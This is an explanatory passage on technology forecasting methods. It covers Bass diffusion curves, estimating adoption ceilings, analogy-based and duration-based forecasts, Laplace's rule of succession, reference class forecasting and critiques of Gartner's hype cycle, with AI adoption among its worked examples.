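Changes of slope are a more common danger than jumps. Launch costs began to fall faster around 2010, METR's doubling time shortened around 2024, and processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, all without a jump. The errors in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts already reflect several such breaks, so a forecaster who uses their error formula should not widen the range again for ordinary changes of slope. An interval based only on the scatter of points around one fitted line does not allow for these changes.

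## Using diffusion curves when the question is adoption

A price can keep falling for decades, but the share of people who use something must stop rising at some point. A forecaster who extends early user growth exponentially will eventually predict more users than there are people. Diffusion curves avoid this by including a ceiling. They are difficult to use mainly because the forecaster has to know the ceiling well before adoption gets near it.

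### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest diffusion curve is the logistic:

share(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *M* is the ceiling, *b* is the early growth rate, and *t*₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential at first, then slows as non-adopters run out. The curve is symmetrical about *t*₀. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes ln(81)/*b* years, which is about 11.6 years if *b* is 0.38.

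In a logistic curve all growth comes from existing users, so it cannot start from zero. The marketing scholar Frank Bass solved this in 1969 by adding a second source of adoption. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, start from the people who will eventually adopt the product, and ask how likely one who hasn't yet done so is to adopt now. In the Bass model that rate is

*p* + *q* × *A*(*t*),

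where *A*(*t*) is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product. The coefficient *p* stands for outside influences such as advertising and press reports, which work even when nobody owns the product. The coefficient *q* stands for the influence of other adopters. That includes recommendations, and also products such as telephones that become more useful as more people have them.

With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, the rate is 3% a year at launch. It reaches 22% a year when half the eventual adopters have the product, and approaches 41% at the end. Yearly sales still fall in the later years, because a rising rate applies to a shrinking number of people. Solving the equation gives the adopted share at any time after launch:

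*A*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)).

Multiplying *A*(*t*) by the ceiling gives the share of the whole population. If *p* is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve. If *q* is smaller than *p*, sales are highest at launch and fall from then on, as they do for blockbuster films. Otherwise yearly sales peak at

*t* = ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*).

For a forecaster with a threshold, the more useful formula is the time at which adoption reaches a given share *s* of the ceiling:

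*t* = ln( (1 + *s* × *q*/*p*) / (1 − *s*) ) / (*p* + *q*).

In the example, *q*/*p* is 12.7 and *p* + *q* is 0.41, so sales peak after ln(12.7)/0.41 ≈ 6.2 years. Adoption reaches half the ceiling after about 6.5 years.

Both coefficients vary a good deal between products, and the table shows how the dates change with them. The last row uses estimates that Lilien and colleagues give for a room temperature control unit, and the other rows use illustrative values.

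| *p* | *q* | 10% of ceiling | Peak sales | 50% of ceiling | 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 2.3 years | 6.2 years | 6.5 years | 11.8 years |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 18.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 5.7 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 25.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

A lower *p* mostly delays the start, while a lower *q* mostly stretches the later part of the curve. In the third row, adoption reaches 10% of the ceiling only five months later than in the first row, but takes almost seven years longer to reach 90%. Early adoption can therefore look strong even if later adoption turns out to be slow.

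### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The Bass equation itself shows why the ceiling is so hard to estimate. Let *N* be the number of adopters so far and *m* the number who will eventually adopt. New adopters per year are then

*pm* + (*q* − *p*)*N* − (*q*/*m*)*N*².

The forecaster can use early sales to estimate *pm*, the starting level, and *q* − *p*, the rate at which sales grow. Only the equation's last term lets the forecaster estimate *m* and *p* separately, and it is tiny while *N* is small. In the first example, when adoption has reached 5% of the ceiling, that term changes yearly sales by about 2%, which ordinary noise would hide.

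For example, one hypothetical product has a ceiling of 40% of households, with *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, and another has a ceiling of 80%, with *p* = 0.015 and *q* = 0.365.

| Years after launch | Households, ceiling of 40% | Households, ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 32.5% | 50.6% |

After three years, nobody could tell the two products apart using a survey. But the second product reaches half of all households within ten years, and the first never reaches half.

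Statistical software will still produce a ceiling from three or four years of data, but the estimate tends to be too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), noticed that published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data. They refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, each 10% increase in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%, lowered *q* by about 10% and raised *p* by about 15%. The same drift appeared in simulated data that followed a Bass curve, so it can happen even when the model is correct. Under conditions typical of marketing data, the estimates of the ceiling and *p* could be 20% too low and the estimate of *q* 30% too high.

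How much this matters depends on the threshold. If the true values are those of the first example and all three errors occur at full size, the forecast peak moves only from 6.2 years to 5.8, because the errors partly cancel. But the forecaster would conclude that adoption will never exceed 80% of the true ceiling, a level it actually reaches in under ten years.

A more flexible model does not fix the drift in the estimates. When Van Den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to the models of six innovations, the estimates drifted more. A forecaster can't add a standard correction either, because Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the drift can run in opposite directions depending on how skewed the curve is. The textbook chapter *Product Adoption and Diffusion* notes that stable estimates require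 data on both the take-off and the slowdown, which are the two events a forecaster most wants to predict.

Lilien and colleagues therefore recommend setting the ceiling from outside information, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and fitting only *p* and *q* to the sales data. But outside estimates can also be unreliable. In their review, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products*, Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) report that people judge unfamiliar products poorly in surveys, and that many will decide only after hearing from other buyers. They also report that managers tend to overestimate the market for a product they have worked on, sometimes deliberately because they are competing for funds. They found little testing of which source of ceilings works best. As with an uncertain threshold, repeating the calculation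 with several ceilings is safer than picking one.

### Borrowing the parameters before launch

Before launch there are no sales data, so forecasters usually take *p* and *q* from analogues, products that went on sale earlier, and get the ceiling separately. The best-known success is a 1992 forecast for satellite television in the United States, made two years before launch. Bass, Gordon, Ferguson and colleagues (2001) describe in *DIRECTV* how they based it partly on a survey of purchase intentions and partly on what they called guessing by analogy. They asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. Bass and colleagues judged the forecast "quite good" against actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999.

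The forecast was made before the event, which is too rare in this field. But it is one case with five yearly observations, which cover only part of the curve. According to Satellite Today (2000), a trade publication, American satellite services added 2.03 million subscribers in their third year, 2.26 million in the fourth and 2.64 million in the fifth. Yearly additions were still rising, so the peak had not arrived and the ceiling remained untested. Other forecasters had also come fairly close. Time's *Cable Gets Dished*, written around the launch, reported that media analysts expected 8 to 10 million customers by 2000, and a table in Satellite Today's *bright future for dbs* (2000) put the total for 1999 at 10.6 million.

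A much larger test gave less favorable results. In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) used the *p* and *q* of 23 consumer electronics products launched in the United States before 1995 to forecast the yearly sales of 21 later ones, including digital cameras, smartphones and DVD players. They measured each error relative to the product's average yearly sales.

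| Source of *p* and *q* | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 14% |
| The best of the 23 analogues, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| Average of all 23 analogues | 53% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Regression on product characteristics | 54% |
| The single most similar analogue | 65% |
| One analogue picked at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics (two sources) | 69% and 103% |

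The most similar analogue did no better than a random one in a statistical test, even though the researchers compared products on 13 characteristics, from portability to how many days' wages they cost. Averaging several analogues helped, and most of the gain came from the first five or six. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that, like DIRECTV's, is based on one well-chosen analogue.

All of these errors also understate what a real forecaster would face, because Goodwin and colleagues took each new product's ceiling from its later sales, which a forecaster could not have known. But their data covered sales rather than first purchases, so replacements and second sets account for some of the error. An older study of 16 firms found an error of 49% for new consumer products, so an error of about 50% is no worse than companies usually manage.

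Part of the problem was that the newer products had a higher *q* than the older ones, even after allowing for their shorter records. The regression method underestimated it by 0.26 on average. In the first example, raising *q* by that much moves the halfway date from six and a half years to under five, so a forecaster who relies on old analogues may date adoption too late. Using only successful products pushes the estimate earlier, and failures are easily left out because a product that failed early rarely leaves enough data to fit a curve. Lilien and colleagues advise including the probability of failure separately, though they concede little is known about how failed innovations sell.

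### Whether the curve beats a simpler method

*Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018), a doctoral thesis at Massey University, compared diffusion models with other methods on 25 series. The series tracked the decline of old technologies, so the results apply to adoption only by analogy, although an old technology often declines as a new one replaces it.

The Bass and logistic curves were consistently the best of the four diffusion models MacRae tried. An average of the 25 series, rescaled to a common level and length, performed about as well as those two. He also gave 12 of the series to an online panel of 250 British managers with forecasting experience. Their pooled forecasts were competitive with the best models, and beat all of them when the managers saw the data as a table rather than a graph. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three data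 points matched or beat the models, the average of past series and the panel.

For a threshold only a year or two away, a forecaster probably loses nothing by extending the recent trend. A diffusion curve becomes worth the trouble for more distant thresholds, where the slowdown in adoption matters, although its ceiling is also least certain there.

### American firms' use of AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and its figures look like the start of a diffusion curve. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. A firm that used a chatbot only for marketing or accounts could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing what it did. A forecaster who fitted one curve to both sets of answers would count such firms as new adopters and get a curve that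 is too steep. The forecaster has to start again from the new question or find a period when the bureau asked both.

The share of firms using AI, measured with the same question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures reported in August 2026 in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate when half of firms will use AI. The forecaster can fit a logistic curve exactly through both figures with any ceiling above 22%.

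| Assumed ceiling | Years from 22% to 50% of firms | Range if both figures are rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | Never |
| 60% | 4.8 | 3.8 to 6.5 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 2.9 to 5.0 |
| 100% | 3.4 | 2.6 to 4.6 |

The last column assumes the published figures could be off by up to half a percentage point. Rounding alone moves the date by about two years, and sampling error would add to that. But the largest uncertainty is whether the ceiling is above 50%, and two figures contain no information about that. A forecaster would need other evidence, such as the share of firms whose work involves much writing or data, or how many small firms adopted earlier kinds of software.

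The survey also counts firms that use AI now, while the Bass model counts first purchases. When a firm drops AI, the survey share falls but the model's share doesn't. A firm counts as a user whether it runs half its operations on AI or only uses it to draft an occasional letter, so these figures are little help in answering Alexander's question of when AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs.

To get a timeline estimate, the forecaster gives each ceiling a probability. It is easy to confuse the diffusion curve with the timeline estimate at this step, because both are S-shaped and run from zero towards one. On the diffusion curve, 50% means that half the firms have adopted AI, while on the timeline estimate it means that the event has an even chance of having happened. If the four ceilings in the table are equally likely, and the middle column is right for each, the probability that half of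 firms use AI is 25% after three and a half years, 50% after four and 75% after five. It then stays at 75%, and the remaining 25% is the chance that it never happens. A fuller version would draw many combinations of ceiling and growth rate at random, calculate a crossing date for each, and count how many fall before each year.

### When to leave diffusion curves out

Diffusion curves don't help with either of Metaculus's questions about general AI. A single demonstration would settle each question, and *p*, *q* and the ceiling can't be used to estimate when an invention will work. A curve can reasonably be used to forecast driverless taxis' share of trips, because these taxis already carry paying passengers.

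A product that is already on sale may still be too early for a Bass curve. Goodwin and colleagues' 2014 review cites research in which really new household durables waited about ten years on average before sales took off, and a Bass curve has no such flat stretch. Bass suggested not applying the model until adoption had reached 1–3% of its peak level. Goodwin and colleagues add that for radical innovations, the chance of finding a product with a similar pattern may be too low to make forecasting by analogy worthwhile. In *Looking ahead!*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Schmidt (2021) treats the start of large-scale diffusion as a separate forecasting problem and selects 38 indicators for it. He validated the approach through interviews about green hydrogen, not on past forecasts, so it is better as a checklist than as a source of dates.

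To forecast wide use of something that does not yet exist, a forecaster needs a distribution for the launch date, taken from another method such as how long similar developments took, and a distribution for the time from launch to wide use. Suppose launch is equally likely in 2030 or 2034, and the spread is equally likely to take 7 or 12 years. If the two are independent, wide use arrives in 2037, 2041, 2042 or 2046, each with a 25% chance. But they may not be independent. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that the longer a household durable took to get from development to launch, the lower its *p* and the longer its sales took to peak. If that holds here, a late launch and a slow spread tend to occur together, so 2037 and 2046 each have more than a 25% chance.

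A flattening diffusion curve is also weak evidence that a technology has stopped improving. The online essay *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* points out that performance follows its own S-curves, with different causes, and that an improvement can open a new market and make adoption rise again. Sales can also dip for reasons unrelated to the ceiling. The studies in Goodwin and colleagues' 2014 review found that sales of many products fell for several years after rapid growth, then recovered to their earlier peak. A forecaster who fits a curve during such a dip will mistake the dip for the ceiling.

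## Using how long similar developments took

A forecaster can estimate a date from how long comparable developments took or from the steps still ahead in the present case. Neither method requires a trend to extrapolate, and either can supply the launch date that a diffusion curve needs. Both tend to give dates that are too early, because successful cases are the easiest to find and the people promoting a project usually write its schedule.

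### What the recorded durations measure

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), Gross, Hanna and colleagues studied 13 technologies, from cars and televisions to nuclear power. They measured the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number in use (or, for power stations, the installed capacity) first reached 20% of its peak. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 years for LCD televisions to 69 for cars. The median time from prototype to market was 18 years, as was the median time from market to 20% of peak use.

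Cars reached this end point in 1954, when Americans had 53 million household vehicles, about 20% of the 258 million they had in 2014. Cars were common long before then, but population and incomes kept growing, which raised the peak and so delayed the 20% mark. For products that are still spreading, Gross and colleagues used the current number in use as the peak, which makes recent technologies look faster than they may turn out to be.

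Other researchers get very different numbers. Gross and colleagues cite estimates of 50 to 70 years from invention to a significant market share, and of 80 to 130 years for a group of energy technologies to dominate worldwide. They also cite quick national changes, such as France's move to nuclear power. They think researchers disagree partly because they choose different end points for their measurements.

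Economists often measure an adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years. They used an economic model to infer each lag from the shape of the growth in use. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), reported an average of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39, so the average alone is a poor guide to any one case. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variance, and differences between countries 18%. Because the average covers poor countries as well as rich ones, it is probably too long for a question about the United States.

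*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital and renewable ones, in 139 countries. The lag averaged 41 years overall, but it fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

Rules of thumb usually cover a longer stretch. Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long* quotes the journalist Tim Lee, who uses the computer scientist Bill Buxton's rule that a breakthrough in computing takes about thirty years to get from the first laboratory prototype to wide use. The computer mouse dates from 1963 and became common in the early 1990s. The ARPANET, the first network of its kind, started in 1969, and American consumers had widely adopted internet access by about 2000. Around 2013, Lee used the rule to predict commercial self-driving cars in the 2020s and wide adoption in the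 2030s. The prediction for the 2020s has held up well, but the rule is based on inventions that became famous.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives separate figures for each stage because he thinks bad predictions often come from jumping between stages. The table shows three of his four time scales, leaving out the one for hype.

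| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | Median 32 years |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention | Adoption in a given country | Average 45 years |
| Fink and colleagues | Invention | Adoption in a given country | Average 41 years |
| Thirty-year rule | Laboratory prototype | Wide use | About 30 years |
| Brooks, research | New research idea | Solid laboratory demonstration | 10–20 years, sometimes far longer |
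| Brooks, deployment | Well-engineered product | Mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| Brooks, economy | Deployment at scale | A reshaped economy | Over 50 years |

Brooks bases his figures on experience and examples, not a count of cases. When a reader suggested that these periods are getting shorter, Brooks called this the mistake of believing that this time is different. The adoption data partly support the reader. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies spread faster throughout the two centuries they studied, so the acceleration began long before computers. But a technology can reach a country quickly and still take 50 years to change its economy. The lags measured for the latest technologies may also be too short because the slowest adopters may still be missing from the data, since no country can yet have taken 30 years to adopt something invented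 in 2005.

### Starting and stopping the clock

People have imagined some technologies for centuries, so counting from the first idea exaggerates how long they took to develop. In Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, Jason Crawford counts only from when an invention is technically possible and somebody would pay for it. He was once surprised that navies had no flag signalling system until the late 1700s. Then he learned that sailors needed telescopes to read the flags at a distance, so the count should start much later.

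For Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026), Brian Potter asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, how much earlier people could have made each of 190 major inventions. He told it to assume a team of skilled engineers and craftsmen with a good workshop, five years and the knowledge of their time. The team could invent one simple missing component but couldn't make scientific discoveries. The model gave a range of dates for 166 of the inventions. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), most appeared fairly soon after they became possible. Aeroplanes, for example, needed a light and powerful engine, which existed from about 1880. The earliest feasible date was therefore the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A few inventions, including the stethoscope and general anaesthesia, came much later than they could have.

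Potter checked the model's factual claims for 20 inventions and found about 97% of them accurate. It is harder to check whether the model identified the prerequisite that held an invention back, and he could judge that only for inventions he knew well. The model also had information about when each invention appeared, and the list included only inventions that eventually did. The study mostly gives forecasters a reason to list the prerequisites and see which are missing. If one is missing, the forecaster has to estimate when it will arrive and count the development time from then.

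Potter also counts any working example, however impractical, whereas Crawford counts an invention only once it is good enough to use. Potter dates the ballpoint pen to 1888, for example, though practical ones came only in the 1930s. A forecaster who uses Potter's short waits to predict when a practical product will arrive could therefore be decades too early.

The end date can be just as unclear as the start date. Bell Labs had a machine that recognised spoken digits in 1952. IBM's Shoebox recognised 16 words in 1962, and a Carnegie Mellon system recognised about a thousand in 1976. Apple put a voice assistant on phones in 2011. Counting from 1952, speech recognition took anywhere from zero to 59 years, depending on which system counts as the end point. When quality rises gradually like this, the forecaster should choose one measurable threshold and use it to date every past case.

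### Turning durations into probabilities

If every case in a class had finished, the forecaster could estimate F(*t*) as the share of cases that finished within *t* years. Real classes also contain cases that are still running and cases that people have abandoned, and these need different treatment.

Gross and colleagues list LED lights at 24 years, but when the data ended in 2016, LEDs were only 0.6% of the light bulbs in British homes and had not reached the 20% mark. Their true duration is therefore longer than 24 years. The standard correction works through the finishing times in order. At each one, the forecaster divides the number of cases that finish by the number still running just beforehand, which gives the chance of finishing then. Multiplying the chances of not finishing gives the share still unfinished. LEDs count among the running cases until year 24 and then drop out.

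With this correction, the share of technologies finished within 32 years falls from 54% to 49%. The median rises from 32 years to 39, because no technology in the sample finished in between. Since a small change in the share can move the median this much, there is good reason to use the whole curve in later steps, not just the median.

Abandoned cases should count towards the probability of "never". Dropping them in this way would assume they still had the usual chance of finishing later. By a rough count, 34 countries have tried to get nuclear weapons and nine have succeeded, taking 14 years on average. A forecaster who knew only the 14-year average would expect most such programmes to succeed, but about three-quarters did not. The forecaster also has to allow for governments choosing to stop, as some did.

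Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, largely because they needed good data, so their 32-year figure applies to technologies that succeed. Failures are harder to find because, as Crawford points out, an invention without a market rarely makes it into the history books. A forecaster can find them by starting with a list compiled before the outcomes were known, such as the projects a research agency funded in a given year, and tracing what happened to every item on it.

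The next correction is for time that has already passed. If a technology has gone *a* years without reaching the threshold, the chance that it will do so within *m* more years is

[F(*a* + *m*) − F(*a*)] / [1 − F(*a*)].

Suppose that engineers built a prototype 30 years ago and the technology is still short of 20% of peak use. Only technologies that took longer than 30 years are still relevant, and the sample has seven known cases: 32, 39, 40, 44, 46, 55 and 69 years. Their median is 44, so the central estimate is another 14 years. Subtracting 30 from the original median of 32 would give only two years, because that median includes technologies that took less than 30 years. Three of the seven finished within the next ten years, which gives a 43% chance that this one will too. Because there are only seven cases, the 95% interval for that chance is wide, from about 10% to 82%.

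The calculation also assumes that the technology will succeed eventually. Suppose instead that only half of such technologies ever do (an invented figure). After 30 years, about 59% of the eventual successes would still be unfinished, along with all of the failures. The chance that this one is an eventual success is then

0.5 × 0.59 / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5) ≈ 37%,

and the chance of success within ten years drops from 43% to 16%. Many years without success should make a forecaster doubt whether the event will happen at all, as well as when.

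### When no class fits

For some events nothing comparable has happened before, and the forecaster may know only that people have tried for *n* years without success. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability even then. It assumes that each year has the same unknown chance *p* of success and that, before the first attempt, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Failures make low values of *p* more plausible. The chance of *m* further failures, averaged over all values of *p*, is

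∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The chance of at least one success within *m* years is therefore *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). After 70 years without success, the chance of success in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. It reaches 50% only after another 71 years.

The starting assumption is generous. Before anyone has tried, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which nobody would believe of a hard problem. If the first-year chance was really 1%, a version of the rule with that starting point replaces the 1 in the denominator with 99, and the ten-year chance after 70 failures is under 6%. (Davidson's extension of the rule, which he made for forecasts of general AI, also changes the starting assumption.)

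The choice of first year can matter even more. In Brooks's history of neural networks, the first computational models of neurons date from 1943, and deep networks overtook conventional methods of labelling images in 2012. In 2026, counting from 1943 gives a ten-year chance of about 11%, and counting from 2012 gives 40%. The rule doesn't determine which year to use. The unit of time matters much less after a long record of failure. After 70 years, counting in months gives a ten-year chance of 12.5%, and counting in decades gives 11%.

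The rule also counts every year as an equal attempt. If ten times as many people work on the problem now as at the start, a recent year should count for more than an early one. The rule ignores partial progress too, so it gives the same answer for a field that has made no progress as for one that has nearly succeeded.

Like a constant yearly chance, the rule assumes that the event will eventually happen. The correction is again to multiply the curve by the chance that the event is possible, but that chance must first be updated for the failures so far. Suppose the forecaster initially gave an 80% chance that the event was possible, and accepts Laplace's other assumptions. Seventy failures would be so surprising if the event were possible that the 80% falls to about 5%, and the ten-year chance to less than 1%. Few people would accept that conclusion for a problem that still attracts researchers.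 It comes mostly from the generous starting assumption, which makes an early success look likely and so makes its absence strong evidence that the event is impossible.

The rule is therefore a fallback for when the forecaster knows almost nothing else. Even a small set of real cases that includes the failures is usually better evidence.

### Adding up the steps that remain

For a dam, a drug or a power station, the forecaster can often list the remaining steps. Some of these have a legal minimum length. The event is unlikely to happen sooner than the sum of these minimums along the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Steps outside that chain are not added because they can run at the same time.

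A legal barrier can be the main reason a technology takes a long time to come into use. Gross and colleagues date combined-cycle gas turbines, which also use the waste heat from burning gas, to 1949. Britain had no commercial plant until 1990, partly because European rules restricted generating power from gas between 1975 and 1990. The technology then took only five years to reach 20% of its peak capacity. A forecaster who had blamed the long wait on the technology itself would have expected it to spread slowly too.

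Adding up the most likely duration of each step can give a badly wrong total. Suppose three steps follow one another, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. Adding the most likely durations gives three years. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing in three years is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%, and the median total is five years. If one cause, such as a shortage of money, delays either all of the steps or none, the project has a 60% chance of taking three years and a 40% chance of taking nine. The forecaster needs a distribution for the duration of each step and some view of how the delays are connected. Each step may also fail outright. If three steps each have an independent 80% chance of success, the event has only a 51% chance of happening at all.

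Even a careful list leaves out the problems that nobody foresaw, as Kahneman's textbook team found. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed a correction called reference class forecasting. The planner collects the overruns of comparable past projects and decides what chance of exceeding the new estimate is acceptable. If that chance is 20%, the planner raises the original estimate by the percentage that would have been enough for 80% of the past projects.

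An early use of this method, in 2004, was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The basic cost estimate was £255 million, and the promoters' own allowance for risk raised it to about £320 million. Based on past rail projects, the basic estimate needed to rise by 40%, to £357 million, to leave an even chance of a further overrun, and by 57%, to £400 million, to cut that chance to one in five. The line opened in 2014, years late and far over budget, but the city had changed its plans since the forecast, so the final cost can't be compared directly with it.

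These figures are for money, but the procedure is the same for time. Suppose the remaining steps add up to seven years, half of comparable projects took at most 1.4 times as long as planned, and 80% took at most 1.9 times as long. The forecast then has a median of about ten years and an 80% point of about 13. The ratios should come from plans at a similar stage, because a plan that already allows for delay needs less correction than a first sketch.

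Company roadmaps need the same treatment, with the company's own record as the reference class if it is long enough. The forecaster compares the dates the company announced in past years with what happened, including products it quietly dropped. Some published dates are targets, as the processor industry's speed projections showed, and the company may not have meant them as even-odds estimates.

A plan may still contain information about the case. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, describes an older correction by Kahneman and Tversky that allows for this. The correction, a form of shrinkage, moves the expert's forecast toward the class average and weights the forecast by how well such forecasts have predicted outcomes. If the planned duration is six years, the class average is ten, and the weight on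 the plan is a half, the result is eight years.

### Which class a case belongs to

The logician John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that the same case can belong to several classes that lead to different estimates. A fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption is both an Englishman of at least fifty and a person with consumption, and his estimated life expectancy depends heavily on which class is used. A class limited to very similar cases is too small to provide enough information, and enlarging it adds cases that behave differently.

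In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim considers how to estimate how long Kim Jong-un will live. One could use the lifespans of North Korean men in general, or those of his relatives (his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82). The lifespans of dictators seem more relevant, especially dictators of small nuclear powers who have seen what happened to Gaddafi, but Kim is the only member of that last class. Manheim argues that every choice of class comes from a model of how the world works. A demographer and a political scientist pick different classes because they have different ideas about what is likely to kill him.

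Manheim, a superforecaster, recommends considering several models. One reader objected that this does not explain how to choose between them, and another proposed weighting the reference classes. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but that a useful model comes first. For a share price, the right model is a random walk. The forecaster then needs a class of shares with similar volatility rather than companies with similar prices, and it matters less exactly which shares are included.

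When data are plentiful, the forecaster can choose a definition of similarity by testing how accurate its forecasts would have been in the past. Theising built classes for forecasting company sales from data on 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019, and tested which definitions of similarity gave reliable probabilities. Definitions based on past sales growth and past profit margins worked well. Technology forecasters rarely have enough data to do this. Theising requires at least 20 members in a class, and Gross and colleagues have only 13 technologies in total.

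With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on which ones the forecaster uses. Perovskite solar cells, which might replace silicon in solar panels, first worked in a laboratory in 2009. The five products in Gross and colleagues' data that replaced an existing consumer product took 20 to 32 years to reach 20% of peak use. At that pace, perovskites would reach the same level between 2029 and 2041. The four electricity technologies took 39 to 55 years, which would mean 2048 to 2064.

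Gross and colleagues suggest that electricity technologies are slow because power stations last for decades and large units take time to scale up, while replacement products benefit from existing infrastructure. Perovskite panels could use silicon panels' existing grid connections and customers, which favours the earlier dates. But buyers expect a panel to last for decades, and manufacturers cannot quickly prove that it will. A forecaster who finds both arguments plausible can keep both classes and give each a weight. Using all 13 technologies as a compromise would give a median of 2041, at the end of one range and seven years before the start of the other.

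## What a hype cycle can add

All four methods so far rely partly on opinion. Managers estimate the ceiling of a diffusion curve, companies publish roadmaps, and investors pay for the work behind many trends. If all these people share the same enthusiasm, they will err in the same direction. The hype cycle is the best-known attempt to describe how enthusiasm for a technology rises and falls.

### How Gartner draws the curve

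Jackie Fenn drew the first hype cycle in 1995, during her first year as an analyst at Gartner, as a single curve with five phases. The innovation trigger is an early demonstration or breakthrough that attracts attention. Expectations then climb to the peak of inflated expectations, helped by a few success stories. They fall into the trough of disillusionment when trials disappoint and some suppliers fail. On the slope of enlightenment, users learn what the technology is good for and suppliers release better versions. On the plateau of productivity, mainstream adoption takes off. The chart spread quickly inside the company, and by 2010 there were 75 reports covering 1,800 technologies, according to a Gartner press release (2010).

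Gartner labels the vertical axis "expectations", though older versions of the chart labelled it "visibility". Fenn and her colleague Mark Raskino explain the shape as a bell curve of enthusiasm on the left joined to an S-curve of the technology's performance on the right. But no unit measures both enthusiasm and performance. The vertical scale also varies with each technology's perceived importance, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*. So an outsider could not measure a technology's height on the curve.

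Gartner says that each phase has its own indicators of market, investment and adoption activity. New Electronics' *IoT set to disappoint, if Hype Cycle is to be believed* reports that one indicator of the peak is "mass media hype". Gartner analysts have described a looser process in interviews. They consider financial forecasts, briefings from suppliers, conversations with clients, press coverage and sometimes Google Trends, then make what one analyst called a judgment call. The analyst responsible for each technology's dot on the chart has to defend its position to colleagues. One analyst estimated that 50 or 60 people argue over a typical chart. These arguments can correct one person's enthusiasm, but probably not enthusiasm that everyone shares.

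### How many technologies follow it

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies on Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar photovoltaics, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's results with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and suggested basing it on a mathematical model so that analysts could quantify their judgements. Three technologies are too few to show how often the hype cycle pattern occurs, but the news and search counts didn't depend on Gartner's opinion.

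In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology data and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. They suggested that researchers could study peaks, disappointments and recoveries without necessarily keeping the model. Their criticism is more about the quality of the evidence than about the share of technologies that follow the curve.

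The investor Michael Mullany came closer to a count by following technologies through Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Few went through a recognisable cycle, and Gartner had not spotted most of the important technologies early. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that the median technology does not obey the hype cycle. He thinks people believe in the cycle because, when they look at technologies in use today, they tend to recall early hype followed by eventual success.

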